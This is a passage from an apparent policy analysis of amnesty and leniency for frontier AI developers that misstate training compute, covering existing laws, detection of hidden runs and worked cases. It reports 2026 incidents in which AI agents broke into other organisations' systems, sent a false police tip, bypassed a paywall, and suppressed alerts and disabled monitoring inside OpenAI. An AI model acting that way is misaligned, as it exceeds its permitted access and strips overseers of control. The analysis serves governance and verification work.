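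This rule gives full leniency for a correction made only after the regulator prompts it, which most programmes for bribery and export violations do not. It would be a very bad rule for false licence statements, because a developer could lie, wait for a letter from the licensing body, and correct the form within 60 days without penalty. It makes more sense for a company that can repair a fault in its chatbot.

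Texas also gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation, for example through adversarial testing, in which staff try to make a system misbehave. Internal reviews also count if the company follows a recognised framework for managing AI risk. The company doesn't have to tell the state what it found, so the defence encourages companies to look for problems, as the milder American audit laws did for polluters, but the authorities may never learn about them.

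Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which never took effect, had a similar defence for companies that discovered and cured a violation. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the governor signed a replacement in May 2026 that relies mainly on notices and drops many of the old safety and testing requirements.

| Law | False statements it covers | What it offers for a voluntary correction |
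|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Wrong or incomplete information given to the Commission | No stated reduction |
| California SB 53 | Misleading claims about catastrophic risk or compliance with the developer's own framework | No stated reduction |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's | None apparent |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | False registration details, reports on new models and responses to verifiers | No stated reduction, but daily penalties stop |
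| Texas | None specific to frontier developers | A defence for violations the company finds itself, and 60 days to cure after a notice |

The laws that cover false statements about frontier models have no provisions for correcting those statements, and the one law that rewards correction mainly covers other conduct. A licensing body therefore could not simply copy its terms for corrections from any of these laws.

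### What companies disclosed in 2026

Nobody has yet tested these laws on a false compute figure. But in 2026, AI companies had to decide what to reveal when their own AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) got into other organisations' computers without permission. These were accidents in testing and training, so they are weak evidence about licence fraud, but they show how AI companies behave when they have bad news that outsiders may discover.

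The best-documented case involves OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models:

| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 20 | OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI announced this publicly |

The earlier dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage of it. The last date comes from the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

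OpenAI went public five days after the victim did, and one day after identifying the agents as its own. Whether its disclosure counts as voluntary depends on the test. OpenAI named itself before anyone else had publicly named it, but the victim was already investigating, so exposure may have been imminent, as it was when Extreme Networks reported too late for a declination.

Anthropic made its announcement on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the incidents dated back as far as April. OpenAI's announcement may have led Anthropic to search its old records, or to publish something it already knew. Only the first would count in the company's favour, but outsiders cannot tell which happened.

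More incidents became public over the autumn. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four non-profit groups against five AI developers, collects some of them. It cites a BBC report of 23 September, two months after the Hugging Face announcement, about an OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government website, which the complaint describes as a healthcare database. Reports emerged in October that an Anthropic model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and that another had got past a paywall on Georgia's vote-count data. ABC News attributed the Philadelphia story to officials, although Anthropic may have told them about it.

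The complaint also says that companies were investigating dozens of possible incidents, then hundreds, then thousands. The rising count could be a sign that they were reluctant to disclose, as with South Korea's nuclear admissions, which came in stages, but an honest company's count would also rise if it kept searching its logs. To tell the difference, an authority needs to know when the company discovered each incident, and the company usually holds the best evidence of that.

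Reporting deadlines have the same weakness. They run from discovery, so a company with poor monitoring discovers its incidents later and gets more time to report them. OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, so the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours would have ended on 23 July and SB 53's 15 days on 4 August. An announcement on 21 July would have met both deadlines if OpenAI had also sent it to the right office. SB 53 might not have required a report at all. It counts a loss of control over a model only if somebody is hurt or killed, though it separately covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control.

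OpenAI and Anthropic made their July announcements without any amnesty, which suggests that companies will disclose accidents when they expect somebody else to find out. Hugging Face had its own records of the attack and could publish them whatever OpenAI did, but a concealed training run has no victim with records of it. Admitting that a test went wrong is also much easier than admitting to lying on a form, so licence applicants would probably be less forthcoming.

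### California's case against OpenAI

The closest thing to enforcement over false statements by an AI developer since October 2026 is a lawsuit California filed against OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without proper safeguards. The state calls this a public nuisance and an unfair or fraudulent business practice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The alleged falsehoods are mostly promises to the public about safety, so the case is quite different from one about a false statement on an official form.

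California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena later that month. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which relays a report by the news site CyberScoop, the state says OpenAI replied with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted messages. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. No court has tested these claims, but if they are right, OpenAI made a familiar kind of partial confession, disclosing that the incidents had happened while holding back much of what an investigator would need.

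An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including detailed technical and independent reports. He said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

Some of the state's evidence comes from what OpenAI chose to publish. Bonta's complaint cites the company's early October report that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites an OpenAI research paper, published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Another developer that expects its disclosures to be used in a lawsuit has a reason to publish less, and California has promised no credit for candour that might offset it.

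Bonta still has good reason to use this material, because if publishing a problem protected a company from being sued over it, a developer could run dangerous tests, write them up and face no consequences. One compromise would be to copy the EU's protection for cartel leniency statements, which would cover a developer's letter of correction but not its server logs.

California also seeks disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices the state challenges. Those profits may be hard to calculate for models the company was still testing. Congress may produce more evidence about who knew what and when. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups want the new majority to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and a committee with subpoena power could ask each company when it learned of its incidents.

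## Arguments for and against an amnesty for AI licence misstatements

Researchers who write about AI agreements have worked far more on catching violations than on what to offer a developer that confesses. No published treaty draft or licensing proposal seems to include an amnesty for false statements about training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, analyse how to detect violations but leave open how to respond to them.

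Some proposals come close to an amnesty. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggest safe harbours that would protect developers from legal liability for taking part in a reporting scheme, along with legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. A developer that lied and now wants to tell the truth could plausibly fall under either the safe harbours or the sanctions.

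*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, recommends safe harbours for auditors and researchers who test models in good faith. It also mentions proposals to shield developers from liability if they submit to audits, but warns that giving a broad shield in exchange for shallow audits would make things worse. Such a shield differs from an amnesty for misstatements because a developer would qualify by accepting an audit rather than by correcting a false statement.

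Scher and colleagues propose paying people to come forward with AI hardware. Under their draft treaty, governments could buy AI chips from their owners, or let owners keep the chips in a monitored building and subsidise the electricity. Governments could also buy broken chips, at a lower price, so that nobody repairs them and uses them in secret.

The arguments about an amnesty are therefore inferences from other fields and from research on how inspectors might find a hidden run.

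### Reasons to offer an amnesty

A large training run is hard to keep secret because engineers, cloud providers and chip suppliers all help to carry it out. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, puts the number of researchers who matter to frontier development at thousands or tens of thousands, which is few enough for rumours to spread. He suggests paying whistleblowers and guaranteeing asylum to them and their families. IAPS's *Issue Brief* describes a 2025 American bill that would use the penalties for export violations to reward people who report them. A developer that fears being reported has a reason to confess first, and an amnesty makes confessing safer.

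An early confession also lets the licensing body test the model. In the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, officials can require tests of models from declared runs, and they use the results to judge whether the compute thresholds are still right. A false figure would distort those judgements. The hypothetical developer used 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and declared 2 × 10²⁶. If its model turned out to be dangerous, officials would conclude that 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to build a dangerous model, and might tighten the rules for honest developers that use only that much. A correction fixes this even long after training has ended.

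Leniency is easiest to justify for honest mistakes. Suppose a developer miscounts a run and discovers the mistake a year later, when its next application requires it to list earlier runs. If admitting the mistake brings a fine, the developer may be tempted to lie by copying the old figure onto the new form.

### Reasons not to offer one

A developer that hid a run on its own has no co-offender who might confess first, so it lacks much of the pressure that makes cartel leniency work. The licensing body could create some of that pressure among the developer's employees. Scher suggests that companies regularly submit statements, signed by at least five employees from different divisions, that no forbidden research is under way. If each signatory were personally liable for a false statement, and only the first to correct it escaped punishment, each would have reason to worry that another would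 come forward first. A developer could defeat this by choosing signatories who know nothing about the run, so the licensing body would have to specify who signs, such as the head of the computing clusters and the finance director.

The lead that a developer gains from a concealed run is harder to undo. The body can order the developer to delete the model, but *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that somebody could carry its weights (the numbers that training produces) out of a data centre on a USB stick. Researchers also remember what they learned. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of them took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100 chips provide. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and finding out which ones still work is the expensive part. A developer can learn this from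 a concealed full-scale run and use it in its next, properly licensed run.

A developer can also use a small confession to explain away evidence of a larger offence. Suppose inspectors calculate that a data centre performed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP more than its owner declared. The owner admits to an unlicensed run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and blames the rest on crashed jobs and testing, but actually used the other 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a second, more powerful model.

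An amnesty just before audits improve could prompt developers to confess because they expect to be caught, but only if the new audits can detect old runs. If chips start keeping activity logs in 2029, the logs will contain nothing about a run in 2028, and a developer that hid one can ignore the amnesty deadline. Sales records, electricity bills and interviews can provide evidence of earlier runs. Scher and colleagues, for example, would collect chip sales records from the previous few years. An amnesty before a search of old records should therefore lead developers to disclose more old runs than one before new hardware arrives. It would also benefit developers that had always planned to confess when discovery came close, which is a reason to charge them something.

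### How inspectors might find a concealed run

A developer's reason to confess depends on how likely it is to be caught, which varies a great deal with where the run took place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes undeclared work on declared chips from work on undeclared chips.

When chips are declared, inspectors at least know where to look. Article VII of a draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence, would have operators declare what their chips are doing and let inspectors rerun some of the work elsewhere to check. These checks cannot reveal a run that was never declared. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) says inspectors would probably need chips with activity logs to find unauthorised runs. Without logs, an inspector in a data centre can see that chips are busy but not what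 they are computing.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips with added security hardware that could prove how much compute a run used. Authorities could then check that every publicly available model matches a reported run. This check would not catch the hypothetical developer's omitted run, because only the developer's own researchers use the resulting model.

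With undeclared chips, the size of the site matters most. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how sites of different sizes look from outside. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, the rate assumed earlier, the training times would be:

| H100 chips at the site | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers, unusual for such a small building | 9.5 months | 3 days |
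| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 79 years | 9.5 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten report that a program for finding data centres in satellite images detected every site in its test sample larger than roughly 10,000 chips and missed every smaller one.

The need for an amnesty therefore depends partly on the licensing threshold. A developer cannot finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a reasonable time at a site that could be mistaken for a hospital, unless it links many such sites. It can finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the treaty by Scher and colleagues, at one such site in a month. A licensing body with a low threshold would have to rely much more on people, including the developers themselves, to reveal hidden runs.

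The table also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. There may be enough missing chips to fill such sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for even after further tracing, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China.

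Informers could reveal a site of any size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers human sources, including interviews and whistleblowers, highly feasible within a year. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection as one of four ways to verify what developers do, because protected employees can credibly vouch for their employer's claims. After a confession, such employees could help the body learn whether the developer has left anything out. But Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as only somewhat useful for finding chips within a country, whatever the size of the site. A small site also has fewer employees who might talk.

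Several weak methods can add up. Suppose a hidden site with 10,000 chips has a 30 percent chance of showing up in satellite images, a 20 percent chance of showing up in sales records, and a 40 percent chance of producing an informer. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one method works is

1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6) = about 66 percent

For a site with 1,000 chips, satellites might be no help and the other chances of detection might be 5 and 15 percent, or about 19 percent overall. These percentages are invented, but a gap between larger and smaller sites is likely. An offer that persuades the owner of the larger site to confess could easily fail to persuade the owner of the smaller one.

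### What the US rule on remote access adds

In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on foreign companies that rent computing power from chips they could not buy. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau had held since 2009 that its export rules did not cover such rentals. The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to give companies from China, Russia and about 20 other places access to computing capacity above a threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. At the rate assumed above, 750 chips would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so the rule covers customers far too small to train a frontier model quickly.

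The records suppliers keep under the US rule on remote access to computing power could help a licensing body. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the bureau expects suppliers to keep records of how data centres check who owns their customers. If a data centre will not provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before going ahead. The rule also counts the combined capacity of linked data centres that share workloads, so a customer cannot stay under the limit by splitting a job across them. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also covers remote access used to train models for the restricted companies.

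Under the rule, some cloud providers may also have offences of their own to report. The rule is part of the export regulations, so a provider that broke it could presumably report itself under the bureau's existing terms and halve its base penalty. That report might expose a customer's concealed run, so the customer would have reason to worry about the provider confessing, much as it would about a co-offender.

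But the rule does little about developers based in the United States or other unrestricted countries, and the ownership records do not show what a customer computed. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, which gives customers a reason to misdescribe their work. It may not survive in its present form. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule does not define remote access and appears to expand the bureau's authority. Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence, but this is not an amnesty, because the bureau's earlier position allowed what they were doing.

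### An arithmetic error

Suppose a developer estimates that a training run will use 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the licensing threshold, and does not apply for approval. Six months later an engineer notices that the count left out several restarts and a round of fine-tuning, and that the true figure is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The offer to such a developer should stay open permanently, because engineers will keep making mistakes like this. A one-time window would not help a developer that finds its error a week after the window closes. The offer should also cover prompted disclosures. Developers will often find a miscount only because an auditor asked about it, and punishing them for a truthful answer would discourage careful answers.

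If the body would have approved the run, it has little reason to take the model away. It could test the model while the developer continues to use it, and suspend the model only if the tests go badly. It should also ask the developer to recount its other runs, since the developer probably used the same faulty spreadsheet for some of them.

This developer is hard to tell apart from one that wrote 9 × 10²⁵ on purpose. The pattern of its errors helps a little. If honest errors were equally likely to go either way, five errors would all understate the compute only one time in 32. But forgotten restarts always make the figure too low, so honest developers will also tend to err in that direction. A run of low figures is a good reason to read the developer's emails, but it doesn't prove fraud. If the emails show that the developer knew the true figure, it should lose the protection for honest mistakes.

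### A run split between two cloud providers

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP without a licence. It orders 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from one cloud provider, saves the half-trained model, and orders the same amount from another provider to finish the job.

*Certified Safe* anticipates this trick and suggests that the regulator also license training close to the threshold. If developers had to report every run above 5 × 10²⁵, the regulator would need to have both orders on file, and the developer would have to split its run into at least four pieces to avoid reporting any of them.

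A one-time amnesty is reasonable for runs that took place before the body published a clear rule on combining orders, when a developer could argue that two orders really were two runs. After that, a developer could split a run across two orders and plan to confess later, so the standing offer of leniency should leave it worse off than if it had applied for a licence. One way is to suspend the model for longer than the time the developer saved. If approval would have taken three months, a five-month suspension would remove the head start, though not what the researchers learned. If the body would have refused to license the run, it should require the developer to surrender the model.

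Excluding prompted disclosures matters more here. The body would probably catch the developer by comparing the two providers' records, and a provider might tell its customer that inspectors had asked for its invoices. The exclusion should therefore apply from the date of the request, whether or not the developer has heard about it. This is hard on a developer that confesses the next day without knowing about the request, and the body could still give it a smaller reduction. But a developer has much less reason to wait for a warning if it knows that one may not come.

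Cloud bills also make it easier to check whether the confession is complete. Suppose the bills show that the developer bought 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of computing over two years, but its corrected forms account for only 3.4 × 10²⁶. The difference is large enough for another run of the same size. If the developer did hide one, it should also lose its immunity for the run it confessed to. The body would need to finish its audit within a fixed period, perhaps a year, because immunity that could disappear at any time would be worth little to developers.

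### A secret run by a state-backed laboratory

Finally, suppose a government laboratory trains a model on 20,000 undeclared chips at a military base. At the assumed rate, training reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in less than five months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a figure of about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, so the site would need roughly 26 megawatts. Some aircraft carriers' reactors produce several times that, so a determined government might not need the public grid. *Article V*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, acknowledges that checking how a country gathers its own chips may not rule out a secret project of this kind.

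An offer of immunity to the laboratory is nearly worthless, because the laboratory cannot accept it without its government's permission. A scientist who confessed alone might go to prison for revealing state secrets, and the asylum guarantee that Scher proposes would help that scientist more than any reduced penalty. Scher also suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee interviews to guard against misconduct, but in this case the people who ordered the secret run would then be present at the interview.

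A government that is secretly building superintelligence needs a different kind of offer. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, other countries could respond to such a project with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. They would have to stop once they had verified that the government had surrendered or destroyed the chips. The government could therefore already get relief by giving up its hardware, without admitting what it had trained.

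The best time for an amnesty is probably when a country joins the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors can track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only at the start. Scher and colleagues propose registering sites with 10,000 or more chips on the first day, sites with about 1,000 by day 10, and sites with about 100 by day 100. A government could use the same period to declare past runs without penalty. But a government that keeps its chips hidden through this period may never face a serious search again.

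After that, the agreement's members should still accept prompted disclosures from governments, but give less in return. The nuclear and chemical cases suggest that governments seldom correct a declaration without outside pressure, so an agreement that rejected late corrections might get no corrections at all. Members would also need short-notice inspections to check for further secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand such inspections, but Scher notes that none has ever done so.

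### Terms for each case

| | Arithmetic error | Split run | State-backed secret run |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the offer is open | Always | Full amnesty once, for runs before a clear counting rule; reduced penalty afterwards | Full amnesty on joining; negotiated terms afterwards |
| Prompted disclosure | Accepted | No immunity, but perhaps a small reduction | Accepted, with less in return |
| The model | Kept unless tests go badly | Suspended for longer than the time saved; surrendered if the run was forbidden | Model and chips surrendered, or placed under inspection |
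| Completeness audit | Recount of other runs | All cloud bills, within a fixed period | Chip records, interviews and short-notice inspections |
| Deliberate omission | Loses protection for honest mistakes | Loses all immunity | Loses relief from sanctions |
| Who must honour the deal | The body, and prosecutors who might suspect a lie | Every country with jurisdiction over the developer or its orders | The governments that could punish the state |

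### Who can promise immunity

Only member governments can stop their prosecutors from charging a developer that the international body has forgiven, and the developer with two cloud providers could face prosecutors in three countries. Each government would probably have to write the promise not to prosecute into its own law, because a promise from one ministry may not bind another or survive a change of government. In the United States, even the Justice Department's agreement might not be enough. California sued OpenAI under state law in November, and another state could sue a developer that had confessed to an international body.

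Governments may find it easier to promise only that they won't use a developer's letter of correction against it in a criminal case. They could still prosecute on other evidence. Developers would value this less than a full amnesty, since a prosecutor who has read the letter knows where to look. Extending the promise to evidence found because of the letter would help, but prosecutors would then have to show where each piece of their evidence came from.

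Some governments would probably refuse either version. The body should publish a list of those that have agreed, so that before a developer sends the letter, it knows which governments could still prosecute it.
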